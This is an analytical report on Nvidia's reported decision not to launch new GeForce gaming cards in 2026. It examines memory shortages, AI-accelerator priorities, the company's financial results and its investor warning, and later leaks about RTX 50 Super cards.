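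ZeroHedge (2026) also wrongly named the RTX 60 series, which nobody had expected so soon, as the GPU that Nvidia would not release in 2026. It wrongly blamed a shortage of HBM, which GeForce cards do not use.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia did not comment directly on the delays. Its spokesperson told The Information that "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained." In a longer statement to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia added, "We continue to ship all GeForce SKUs", and said it was working closely with suppliers to get as much memory as possible. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a particular version of a product.) Nvidia gave Insider Gaming the same statement, according to *Nvidia Won't Release A New Graphics Card This Year* (Straw, 2026).

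The statement was at least three weeks old. Nvidia had sent the same statement, word for word, to Tom's Guide on January 15, when the question was whether it had dropped the RTX 5070 Ti. It had also given it to the German site Hardwareluxx, which had asked how the memory market was changing the GeForce range. Nvidia therefore did not write it with Kicker or the RTX 60 series in mind.

The second sentence contradicted the January rumor, because a company that ships every model has not discontinued one, but it did not contradict The Information's main claims in February. Nvidia had never announced Kicker or the RTX 60 series, so it could not "continue to ship" either. The statement also didn't rule out a production cut, since Nvidia could keep shipping every model in smaller numbers. Nvidia's admission that memory was short makes the reported motive more plausible but doesn't show what the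 managers decided.

Harper, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Super And RTX 60 Launch Timing*, wrote that the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied any delay. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* opened with a similar caution that Nvidia had not confirmed a policy of no launches in 2026. The lack of a denial is weak evidence of a delay, because chip companies often decline to discuss unannounced products.

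### The claim of a first year without a new gaming GPU in three decades

Ma and Liu gave no source for their claim that 2026 would be the first year in three decades without a new Nvidia gaming GPU, but the claim is easy to check against public release dates. The table lists one or two prominent launches for each year. "Addition" means a new model, or a new series of models, based on a GPU design that Nvidia introduced in an earlier year.

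| Year | Gaming launch | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NV1 | Nvidia's first product |
| 1996 | None | – |
| 1997 | RIVA 128 | New generation |
| 1998 | RIVA TNT | New generation |
| 1999 | RIVA TNT2, GeForce 256 | New generation |
| 2000 | GeForce2 | New generation |
| 2001 | GeForce3 | New generation |
| 2002 | GeForce4 | New generation |
| 2003 | GeForce FX | New generation |
| 2004 | GeForce 6 | New generation |
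| 2005 | GeForce 7 | New generation |
| 2006 | GeForce 8 | New generation |
| 2007 | GeForce 8800 GT | Addition |
| 2008 | GeForce 9, GTX 280 | New generation |
| 2009 | GTX 285, GTX 275 | Addition |
| 2010 | GTX 480, GTX 580 | New generation |
| 2011 | GTX 560 Ti, GTX 590 | Addition |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | New generation |
| 2013 | GTX 780 | Addition |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | New generation |
| 2015 | GTX 960, GTX 980 Ti | Addition |
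| 2016 | GTX 1080 | New generation |
| 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti | Addition |
| 2018 | RTX 2080 | New generation |
| 2019 | GTX 1660 Ti, RTX 20 Super cards | Addition |
| 2020 | RTX 3080 | New generation |
| 2021 | RTX 3060, RTX 3080 Ti | Addition |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | New generation |
| 2023 | RTX 4070, RTX 4060 | Addition |
| 2024 | RTX 40 Super cards | Addition |
| 2025 | RTX 50 series | New generation |

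Nvidia last went a year without releasing a new gaming GPU in 1996, thirty years before 2026. The company was then in poor financial shape. The NV1 had sold badly, and Nvidia had spent a year on a console graphics chip for Sega, which Sega eventually rejected. Tom's Guide was wrong to write that Nvidia had released a gaming GPU every year since the early 1990s, because the company had nothing on sale before 1995 and released nothing new in 1996.

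The unbroken run from 1997 to 2025 depends on counting refreshes and other additions. Ten of those 29 years, including 2023 and 2024, had no new generation, so a year without one would be ordinary if only new generations counted. TechRadar took the claim to cover both new products and refreshes such as the Super cards. The claim is correct on that reading, and it does not depend on obscure variants, because even the years without a new generation had well-known cards, such as the 8800 GT in 2007 and the GTX 1080 Ti in 2017.

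Ma and Liu's claim about a new graphics processing unit is harder to support if the term is read literally, as a chip rather than a card. By that reading, 2024 had already passed without a new gaming product, because the RTX 40 Super cards released that year all used chips that Nvidia had introduced in 2022 or 2023. Kicker would probably not have brought a new chip in 2026 either, since the leaked Super cards appeared to use existing ones.

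At the other extreme, Nvidia could release very little in 2026, such as an existing card with a different amount of memory. Zuhair (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Won’t Launch the RTX 50 SUPER Series This Year*, also pointed to the N1X and N1, Nvidia's planned Arm-based PC processors, as the only consumer launch still expected. These are not graphics cards, so they would not help someone hoping to replace the card in a desktop PC.

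## Why Nvidia put AI accelerators ahead of gaming cards

Nvidia's main AI accelerators use HBM, so the company could not fit them with the GDDR7 modules meant for an RTX 5080 Super. The usual account of the delay, which TrendForce passed on from The Information, is that Nvidia gave its limited memory to AI accelerators instead of gaming cards, but this is literally wrong for most accelerators. Holding back gaming cards could help the AI business only through what the two share, which is wafers, suppliers, some professional products and TSMC's factories.

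### Where the two supplies meet

Because HBM needs many more wafers per gigabyte, growing HBM orders leave fewer wafers for GDDR7. But ordering less GDDR7 may not get Nvidia more HBM, since a memory maker may use the freed wafers for server DDR5 and sell it to another customer. Nvidia gains HBM only if the maker agrees to swap one order for the other.

Nvidia buys both GDDR7 and HBM from the same three companies. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said it was working closely with all three to increase the capacity its plans require. Nvidia's orders are so large that it could plausibly get more HBM by accepting less GDDR7, but nobody has reported such a deal, so this remains unproven.

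Professional cards compete with gaming cards for memory more directly, because both use GDDR7. The RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia sells in workstation and server versions, has 96GB of GDDR7 in thirty-two 3GB modules. The rumored 24GB RTX 5080 Super would need eight, so one RTX PRO 6000 uses enough modules for four of these delayed gaming cards.

Nvidia was selling many more professional products at the time. In the quarter that ended on January 25, 2026, gaming revenue fell by $538 million from the previous quarter, while professional visualization revenue rose by $561 million, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. Nvidia attributed the fall to retailers' and distributors' stocks returning to normal after the holidays, and the rise to exceptional demand for Blackwell. The two amounts may be close by coincidence, and some professional products, such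 as the DGX Spark desktop computer, don't use GDDR7. Still, Nvidia evidently had GDDR7 for professional cards in the quarter when its managers delayed Kicker. By October there was a rumor that Nvidia would stop making the RTX 5090 and keep that card's GPU for professional cards, according to Silva's *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*.

TSMC makes the GPUs for both gaming cards and AI accelerators. It makes RTX 50 chips on its 4N process, which belongs to the same 5nm family as the process for the Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia was selling in December 2025. Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it uses TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes as well as CoWoS packaging, which GeForce cards do not need. The move to 3nm should eventually ease competition for the older production lines, but it had not gone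 far by October. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter, out of data-center revenue that Nvidia put at $107.6 billion. TSMC's capacity could also have limited gaming cards, but The Information's sources blamed memory.

### Rubin CPX, the accelerator that was to use GDDR7

In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a data-center accelerator that would have needed the same kind of memory as a gaming card. An AI model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer one piece at a time, rereading much of its data for every piece. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX for the first stage, since only the second needs the very high bandwidth of HBM. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025)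 described it as a chip that heavily favored computing power over memory bandwidth.

Lockwood writes in *Rubin CPX* that Nvidia planned to release the accelerator at the end of 2026, and that each one would carry 128GB of GDDR7, the same amount as eight RTX 5080s combined. When Nvidia's managers delayed Kicker in December 2025, they may therefore have expected to need large amounts of GDDR7 for data centers within a year.

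Nvidia had dropped Rubin CPX from its roadmap by its GTC conference in March 2026. Chief executive Jensen Huang did not mention the chip there, and it was missing from the slides, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Company representatives told the press at the conference that Nvidia was concentrating on chips from Groq, whose technology it had brought into Vera Rubin, ServeTheHome reported. Groq's chips replaced Rubin CPX on the roadmap, but they do a different job, speeding up the second stage.

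Later accounts disagree about whether Nvidia cancelled the chip or only postponed it. PC Gamer relayed a report from the Korean outlet The Elec that Nvidia had placed no matching orders for circuit boards or GDDR7, and that the industry considered the project effectively cancelled. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* described it as delayed until Feynman, the generation Nvidia plans for 2028. A still later but weak source, 0dev's *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, reported that Nvidia was aiming for mass production in the first quarter of 2027, with 168GB of HBM4 in place of the GDDR7. None of these accounts describes Nvidia selling the GDDR7 version in 2026.

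TrendForce's July finding suggests that memory makers did not keep producing the same amount of GDDR7. If so, the chip's disappearance would not necessarily leave more for gaming cards, the benefit PC Gamer thought it might bring.

### Revenue per gigabyte

Comparing products by price per gigabyte of memory gives a rough idea of what Nvidia gives up when it uses memory for one instead of another. Gaming cards have public prices, but Nvidia sells accelerators mostly as parts of large systems, so their revenue has to be estimated.

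On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at $40 billion for each gigawatt of data center using Vera Rubin. Kress also said that a 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs in each generation of equipment. A Rubin GPU has 288GB of HBM4. Together these figures give:

- revenue for the site = 4.25 × $40 billion = $170 billion
- revenue per GPU = $170 billion ÷ 1.5 million = about $113,000
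- revenue per gigabyte of HBM = $113,000 ÷ 288 = about $390

Blackwell is the fairer comparison for December 2025, because Vera Rubin was not yet on sale when Nvidia's managers made their decision. Kress put Blackwell at $25 billion per gigawatt. Assuming each GPU and its share of the system draw about 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt supports 500,000 GPUs at about $50,000 each.

| Product | Memory | Price or revenue | Per gigabyte | Basis |
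|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 16GB GDDR7 | $999 | $62 | US launch price |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB GDDR7 | $1,999 | $62 | US launch price |
| RTX 5090, October 2026 | 32GB GDDR7 | $6,000 | $188 | Market price reported by Silva |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96GB GDDR7 | $8,500 | $89 | Estimated 2025 price |
| Blackwell Ultra, per GPU | 288GB HBM3e | $50,000 | $174 | Estimate for a whole system |
| Vera Rubin, per GPU | 288GB HBM4 | $113,000 | $390 | Estimate for a whole system |

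At 2025 prices, the RTX PRO 6000 brought in about 40% more revenue per gigabyte of memory than either gaming card. But it sold for more than four times as much as the RTX 5090, which uses the same GPU design. Nvidia therefore has a much stronger reason to favor the professional card if GPUs are scarce than if memory is.

The accelerators' lead looks very large, but it depends on what the calculation counts. The system figures cover CPUs, networking and other equipment as well as the GPU, but leave out a second pool of memory. In Vera Rubin, every two GPUs share a CPU that can carry up to 1.5TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power kind of DRAM, or 750GB for each GPU. Including that memory lowers revenue to about $109 a gigabyte. HBM also uses more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. If each gigabyte of HBM counts as three of ordinary DRAM, a fully equipped Vera Rubin system brings in only about $70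 for each gigabyte of ordinary DRAM that the same wafers could have produced, not far above the RTX 5080's $62.

That comparison overstates Nvidia's revenue from the gaming card, because board partners, distributors and shops all take a share of the $999, while the Vera Rubin figure is Nvidia's own revenue. The table also leaves out the cost of HBM and CoWoS packaging, which are both expensive. At the $3 to $5.50 a gigabit that TrendForce expects for HBM4 in 2027, the 288GB on one GPU would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. Adding 750GB of LPDDR5X at October's DDR5 price would bring the total memory cost to roughly a quarter of the system's revenue. For an RTX 5080, 16GB at that DDR5 price would cost about 42% of the launch price. GDDR7 has no published contract price, so the 42% figure is only a guide, but it suggests that expensive memory reduces profit more on a gaming card.

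The accelerators' advantage is much clearer when revenue is measured per square millimeter of TSMC's silicon. The RTX 5080's GPU covers 378 square millimeters and brings in about $2.60 of retail revenue per square millimeter. A Blackwell accelerator has roughly 1,600 square millimeters of GPU silicon and, at the estimated price of $50,000, brings in about $31 per square millimeter. Even if half of that revenue came from other parts of the system, the accelerator would bring in around six times as much per square millimeter as the RTX 5080.

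### Operating margins

Nvidia's accounts provide better evidence of profit, though not for GeForce alone. They divide the company into two segments. Compute & Networking contains the data-center and automotive businesses, and Graphics contains GeForce and the workstation GPUs. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its filing for fiscal 2026, gives revenue and operating income for each, from which the margins follow:

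| Fiscal year | Compute & Networking margin | Graphics margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 67.5% | 43.2% |
| 2025 | 71.3% | 35.5% |
| 2026 | 67.3% | 40.8% |

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's Compute & Networking segment had operating income of $130.1 billion on revenue of $193.5 billion, a margin of about 67%. The Graphics segment had operating income of $9.2 billion on revenue of $22.5 billion, a margin of about 41%. The Information reported similar margins of about 65% and 40% for the nine months to October 2025.

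GeForce's margin could be higher or lower than the Graphics segment's 41%. Gaming brought in $16.0 billion in fiscal 2026, so almost $6.5 billion of the segment's revenue came from other products. Professional visualization and a small category for computer makers account for at most $3.8 billion. The rest, at least $2.6 billion, must be revenue that Nvidia counts under data center or automotive in its sales by market. Some of it may come from GDDR7 cards for servers, but Nvidia does not identify it in the filing. If professional cards have higher margins than gaming cards, as their prices suggest, GeForce's margin is below the segment average.

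Both segments' margins also depend on how Nvidia splits shared engineering costs, since GeForce and the accelerators use related designs and much of the same software. An average margin also doesn't show the profit on one more card. Nvidia had already paid to design Kicker by December 2025, so the profit it gave up by not selling the card would have been larger than a margin including development costs implies.

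Nvidia's AI business had much higher margins than its gaming business well before the pause. The gap was almost 36 percentage points in fiscal 2025, wider than in fiscal 2026, yet Nvidia launched the RTX 50 series four days after fiscal 2025 ended. Higher AI margins did not stop it from releasing gaming cards while it could get enough parts for both businesses.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

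Nvidia's supply commitments are its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity it has not yet received. Gerut (2026) reported in *What AI bubble?* that these commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026. Nvidia said it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". The $44.9 billion increase was nearly three times Nvidia's gaming revenue for all of fiscal 2026.

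That quarter included the December decision to delay Kicker, so Nvidia held back a gaming card while placing very large orders for other products. The January figure does not separate memory from TSMC wafers, packaging or other purchases. By July 2026, memory was the main reason for the growth. According to Jon Peddie Research, Kress said commitments had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, "primarily for memory procurement". In November the total reached $390 billion. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* also identifies this sum as commitments to suppliers.

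These sums are separate from Nvidia's other commitments, which don't buy memory for its products. Shilov's figure of $540 billion covers commitments to both suppliers and customers, so about $150 billion of it is not for supplies. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists the other commitments in August, including $29 billion for renting cloud computing, data-center leases, equity investments and up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

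Nvidia's supply commitments suggest that it could have afforded memory for gaming cards. Adding 8GB to each of ten million cards, a round number chosen for illustration, would take 80 million gigabytes. At October 2026's DDR5 price, that would cost about $2.1 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the $390 billion in commitments. But commitments made in one quarter don't provide memory modules by the next, and part of their growth comes from rising prices. Nvidia has not said how much GDDR7 it ordered.

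### Shortage, margins, competition or cost

Nvidia has good evidence that the shortage is real. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in the following fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold Nvidia to about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. If Nvidia cannot fill its accelerator orders, it probably isn't limiting gaming cards merely because it dislikes selling them. But a shortage alone doesn't explain why Nvidia gave gaming cards lower priority, or why professional cards could get 3GB modules when the RTX 50 Super could not.

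Higher margins on AI accelerators and scarce memory together help explain the choice better than either does alone, since a company with enough memory for both products would normally sell both. This explanation matches what managers reportedly told employees about putting AI chips first. It accounts particularly well for the loss of GDDR7 to professional cards. It applies less directly to accelerators that use HBM, because making fewer gaming cards would help supply them only if it persuaded a memory maker to produce more HBM for Nvidia.

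The lack of pressure from AMD, which HotHardware suggested as a factor, is a weaker explanation. Nvidia's fastest cards already had no challenger in 2025, when the company was designing Kicker and scheduling it for 2026, so this cannot explain why the plan changed in December. AMD was also a real competitor at lower prices. Weak competition probably made the delay less harmful to Nvidia but did not cause it.

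The refresh may also have stopped making commercial sense. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost less than $26 at the end of 2025. If a 2GB GDDR7 module had cost $26 and a 3GB module three times as much, the multiple TrendForce reported, the memory for a 24GB RTX 5080 Super would have cost $624, against $208 for the 16GB card. Nvidia would have had to absorb the extra $416 or charge much more for a card that was only slightly faster. Buyers were unlikely to expect a large increase, because the RTX 40 Super cards had kept or lowered the launch prices of the models they replaced. These module prices are guesses, but Nvidia would have faced the same problem even if the difference were half as large.

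Nvidia has had more room to pass such costs on to AI customers. In August Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and forecast that gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then settle at 72–73% as price increases took effect. Because Nvidia expects margins above 70% even after paying for the memory in its accelerators, it has less reason to find out whether gamers would accept higher prices.

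Neither memory makers' December 2025 offers to Nvidia nor Nvidia's own cost estimates are public. The offers would show whether 3GB modules were unavailable or merely expensive, and the estimates would show whether Kicker could have made a profit. Nvidia's later choices could still help show which explanation is right. If modules became cheap and plentiful and Nvidia kept them for professional cards, margins would look like the main reason. If Nvidia released the cards at much higher prices while memory was still scarce, that would point to cost. A sudden launch in response to a new AMD card would mean that competition had mattered more than it now appears to.

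## Nvidia's warning to investors in February 2026

On February 25, 2026, twenty days after The Information's report, Nvidia published its results for the quarter that ended on January 25 and warned investors that short supply would hold back its gaming business. This warning carries more weight than the leaks or the January press statement because Nvidia repeated it in its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where misleading investors can bring legal penalties. But the warning is much narrower than The Information's report, and some outlets read more into it than Nvidia had said.

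### The results for the quarter and the year

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter, up 73% from a year earlier. Analysts had expected $66.2 billion, according to Visible Alpha's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). Data centers brought in $62.3 billion and gaming $3.7 billion. The pause followed a record year for gaming, which brought in $16.0 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026.

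The table gives the figures that Nvidia published for each part of its business, in millions of dollars, with shares calculated from them.

| Business | Quarter to January 2025 | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to January 2026 | Share of latest quarter | Fiscal 2026 | Share of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 35,580 | 51,215 | 62,314 | 91.5% | 193,737 | 89.7% |
| Gaming | 2,544 | 4,265 | 3,727 | 5.5% | 16,042 | 7.4% |
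| Professional visualization | 511 | 760 | 1,321 | 1.9% | 3,191 | 1.5% |
| Automotive | 570 | 592 | 604 | 0.9% | 2,349 | 1.1% |
| Computer makers and other | 126 | 174 | 161 | 0.2% | 619 | 0.3% |
| Total | 39,331 | 57,006 | 68,127 | 100% | 215,938 | 100% |

Gaming revenue grew by 41% in fiscal 2026, but data-center revenue grew by 68%, so gaming's share of yearly revenue fell from 8.7% in fiscal 2025 to 7.4%.

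Some published percentages do not match these figures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* put gaming GPUs at 11.45% of revenue. The article added up all revenue outside the data center, including automotive, to get $22.2 billion, then apparently divided by data-center revenue instead of total revenue. The correct share for everything outside the data center is 10.3%.

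Nvidia's data-center business supplied about 93% of the company's growth over the year. TechSpot put that share at 75%, which is actually the rate at which the data-center business grew.

Nvidia's Graphics segment covers more than gaming, so its figures can also give a misleading picture of gaming sales. The segment's revenue rose 6% from the previous quarter while gaming revenue fell.

### Up 47% or down 13%

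Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 47% from the same quarter a year earlier but fell 13% from the previous quarter. The yearly comparison removes most of the effect of holidays. The comparison with the previous quarter shows recent shifts sooner, but it also includes seasonal changes. Visible Alpha's description of the gaming results as "softer" fits only the comparison with the previous quarter.

The fall from the previous quarter was 12.6%, based on unrounded figures. Blackwood's *Nvidia results for fourth-quarter and Fiscal 2026* gives it as 14%, the result of using the rounded figures of $4.3 billion and $3.7 billion. It also wrongly gives the yearly growth as 13%.

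The 47% rise looks better than it was because the year-earlier quarter was poor. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Warns* (2024) reported that Nvidia had told investors in November 2024 to expect lower gaming revenue for that quarter because of supply constraints. The quarter also ended four days before the first RTX 50 cards went on sale. On Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress credited the growth partly to "improved supply", but the comparison was with a quarter when supply was short. Supply could have improved over the year and still have been getting worse by January 2026.

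### Holiday stock or an early shortage

Nvidia's explanation for the sequential fall was that channel inventory had "naturally moderated" after strong holiday demand. Channel inventory is the stock that board partners, distributors and shops hold between Nvidia and the final buyer. Nvidia generally records revenue when it ships a GPU to one of these companies, which may be weeks before a gamer buys the finished card. Measured at Nvidia's prices:

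- gaming revenue = what gamers bought + change in channel inventory

A fairly small change in stock can therefore change revenue a good deal. Suppose gamers bought the same $3,996 million worth of Nvidia's products in each of the two quarters. If the channel added $269 million of stock before the holidays and then ran it down by the same amount, Nvidia's revenue would be $4,265 million in the first quarter and $3,727 million in the second, which match the actual figures.

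Tom's Hardware accepted this account and called the fall seasonal. Zuhair instead blamed the memory shortage in *NVIDIA’s QoQ Gaming Revenue Takes a Hit as the Company Warns Gamers*, citing limited supplies of mainstream cards and price rises "over the past few weeks". However, most of those weeks came after the quarter had ended.

Better evidence comes from within the quarter. On January 15, ten days before the quarter ended, Nvidia told Tom's Guide that memory supply was constrained. Mujtaba reported that Asus said at about the same time that the constraints had affected output and restocking of the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16GB RTX 5060 Ti. Mujtaba's price survey of January 16 suggests that the shortage affected some cards more than others. An RTX 5060 was still available at its $299 launch price or less, while the cheapest RTX 5080 cost $300 more than at launch.

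TweakTown had also relayed a January leak claiming that Nvidia had cut GeForce supplies by 15–20%. If the cut covered only the last four weeks of the thirteen-week quarter, it would have lowered revenue by about 5–6%, less than half of the actual fall. A cut lasting the full quarter would have lowered revenue by more than the actual fall. Without a start date, the leak can't establish how much of the fall came from reduced supply. Higher prices or a shift to more expensive cards could also have offset part of any revenue lost from selling fewer cards.

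The two explanations also overlap, because channel inventory falls whether board partners order fewer GPUs or Nvidia ships too few and partners sell from stock. Only the word "naturally" in Nvidia's explanation suggests that partners ordered less. Kress called channel inventory "healthy", which suggests that shops in general had not run out. Most likely, the end of holiday stocking caused much of the fall and the shortage added to it in the last weeks. Nvidia does not publish the unit shipment and channel stock figures that would show how much each contributed.

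### The wording of the warning

In the written commentary that accompanied the results, Nvidia said it expected limited supply to be "a headwind to Gaming" from the first quarter of fiscal 2027 onward. Kress said nearly the same in opening the call, giving the period as "Q1 and beyond". The written warning also appears in the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of Nvidia's annual report, which the company filed at 4:42 p.m. New York time, eighteen minutes before the call, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). The gaming section of the press release, which many more people read, did not include the warning.

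In company results, a headwind is something that makes revenue lower than it would otherwise have been, though revenue can still grow. Nvidia did not estimate the size of this headwind. The warning covered the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ran from January 26 to April 26, 2026, and "beyond", with no end date.

Kress added that demand from final buyers remained strong. Together with healthy channel inventory, this meant that Nvidia expected to sell fewer gaming products than people wanted because it could not make enough of them. The surge in memory prices supports that explanation even without Nvidia's word, which matters because companies have a reason to prefer it: weak demand worries investors more than short supply does. Kress's account also counts against one of Fudzilla's two explanations for the rumored production cuts, that Nvidia expected fewer people to buy PCs.

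The warning mattered little to investors because gaming was small next to Nvidia's total revenue. Nvidia expected revenue of $78.0 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, and Kress said data centers would provide most of the growth. If gaming revenue had dropped by a fifth, the loss of about $745 million would have been less than half of that 2% margin, which was $1.56 billion. In May, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter. Its shares were down more than 4% around midday on the day after the February results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia tops Wall Street’s expectations again as data center revenue surges 75%* (2026), but a weaker outlook for gaming, which made up 5.5% of revenue, is an unlikely cause.

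### Who said supply would be "very tight"

Twelve analysts asked questions on the call, and only one, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research, brought up gaming. Rasgon asked Kress first about data-center growth, and then whether gaming could still grow in fiscal 2027 or whether memory would put it under more pressure.

In the call's most quoted remark about gaming, Nvidia replied that it would love to have more supply, but "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight". It said yearly growth might be possible if things improved by the end of the year, but it was too early to know.

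Notebookcheck's *Nvidia CEO claims GPU supply unlikely to stabilize in the near future* and Tom's Hardware attributed these words to chief executive Jensen Huang. GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s comments on supplies for gaming chips*, TechSpot and Zuhair attributed them to Kress. The corrected transcript on Nvidia's investor site shows that Kress gave the whole answer.

The transcript also shows that Rasgon brought up memory, while Kress spoke only of "supply", both in this answer and in the opening remarks. Zuhair's account, in which Kress told analysts that Nvidia could not secure enough memory, is therefore more specific than Kress's answer. Kress very probably meant memory, since the question was about memory and Nvidia had named it in January, but the February wording would also cover a shortage of GPUs from TSMC.

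Taken literally, "a couple quarters" meant tight supply until late July 2026. "The end of the year" could mean December or the end of fiscal 2027 in January. Kress described what might follow if supply improved by then, but did not predict that it would.

Even with an improvement, it would have been difficult for gaming revenue to exceed the fiscal 2026 total of $16.04 billion. If revenue had stayed at $3.73 billion in each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2027, it would have had to average about $4.29 billion in the last two, slightly more than in the quarter before the 2025 holidays, when partners were stocking up. Tom's Hardware thought GeForce sales might be lower than a year earlier in both of the first two quarters. Nvidia stopped publishing separate gaming figures in May, so outsiders cannot check either possibility directly.

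### Comparison with the report of February 5

Nvidia confirmed in the warning that supplies of its gaming products were tight and that it expected them to stay tight. The Information's report had relied on the same premise, but so had Nvidia's statement in January. In February, Nvidia added a rough estimate of how long the shortage would last and acknowledged that it would lose revenue as a result.

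The warning did not confirm that Nvidia was cutting production of RTX 50 GPUs, a claim The Information had from one person. A cut would fit what Kress said about tight supply, but supply can also fall short of demand while production is steady or even rising.

Kress also did not say that AI accelerators came first. PC Gamer's *We expect supply constraints to be the headwind to gaming in Q1* contrasted her gaming warning with her statement on the same call that Nvidia had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters", a period at least as long as the expected gaming shortage. PC Gamer inferred that much of this supply was for AI hardware. Nvidia's forecast supports this, since the company expected total revenue to grow by almost $10 billion in one quarter, mostly from data centers, while warning about gaming. Kress said supplies for Nvidia's advanced architectures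 were tight as well, so AI customers were also waiting, but Nvidia expected to ship them much more than before and made no such promise to gamers.

Nvidia said nothing about new cards. TechSpot took the warning as "essentially confirming" that no RTX 50 Super cards would arrive soon, and perhaps ever. The warning doesn't support so strong an inference, because a company can launch a card that it expects to be scarce, as Nvidia had done with the most expensive RTX 50 models a year earlier. The shortage did make a Super launch less attractive, since the new cards would need more memory and Nvidia was already struggling to supply the existing models. This makes The Information's account of a delay more believable, but it is not evidence that managers made the decision in December or that it covered all of 2026.

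Kress listed DLSS 4.5, a monitor technology called G-SYNC Pulsar and faster AI software for PCs as recent gaming news, but no graphics card. No analyst asked about the next graphics card. Nvidia told investors in its annual report that it was releasing new data-center architectures every year, but gave no schedule for gaming in that passage.

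## The RTX 50 Super and RTX 60 cards after the report

Between The Information's report in February 2026 and early December, Nvidia announced no RTX 50 Super card and gave no date for the RTX 60 series. Nearly all the news about these cards came from leaks, mostly from a few X accounts, forums and websites that many other outlets repeated.

Leaks about the Super series already conflicted early in the year. In January, a post on Board Channels claimed that Nvidia had told its partners the series was delayed indefinitely, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER Series 'delayed indefinitely' as NVIDIA informs its partners*. The post blamed memory costs and demand for data-center and workstation GPUs, and said AMD had no new card coming in 2026. Another report, which Notebookcheck later cited, came a few days after The Information's article and put at least one Super card in the third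 quarter of 2026, but none launched that quarter.

### The June claims of a launch in 2026 or at CES 2027

In early June, MEGAsizeGPU reversed its January claim of a year without new gaming GPUs, posting on X that the "RTX 50 Super is back on track". The account also mentioned a 12GB version of the RTX 5060, possibly named the RTX 5060 Super. Nasir (2026), in *Nvidia is reportedly still planning fabled RTX 50 Super series for 2026*, took the leak to mean a launch that year, but the post, as quoted in PCGamesN's *If these new Nvidia RTX 50 Super series rumors are true*, gives no date.

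Days later, Benchlife wrote, without identifying its source, that the cards would probably arrive around CES 2027 at the earliest. Tech Times' *RTX 50 Super Reportedly Slipping to 2027* (2026) wrote that "multiple outlets" now reported the later date, but the two it named for this, VideoCardz and Notebookcheck, were repeating Benchlife. The earlier date also came from a single source. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs may launch in early 2027* could suggest there was a second, because it credited the 12GB RTX 5060 to "@Zed__Wang", but that is MEGAsizeGPU's handle on X.

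According to Notebookcheck's *There is still hope*, the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead expected the cards in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, a range that covers both dates.

None of these leaks explained why Nvidia would revive the cards while memory was still scarce. Club386 wondered whether Nvidia expected prices to fall or had capacity left over from its professional cards. The second idea has some support. TrendForce found in July that the RTX PRO 6000, which also uses 3GB modules, had generated fewer GDDR7 orders than expected. Competition is a less likely reason, since Tech Times noted that AMD's board partners expected its next generation in mid-to-late 2027 or later.

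PCGamesN thought the cheaper Super cards would matter most to players. It had found that the RTX 5070 effectively could not run *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* at maximum detail, even at 1080p, because the game filled all 12GB of VRAM. PCGamesN considered 16GB enough for any realistic gaming use.

### The July report of cards at a board partner

In mid-July, VideoCardz, a graphics card news site, reported that at least one board partner had already received RTX 50 Super cards. Nvidia had reportedly told partners to hold the launch because 3GB modules cost too much, and had given no new date. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners*, noted that VideoCardz cited an anonymous source.

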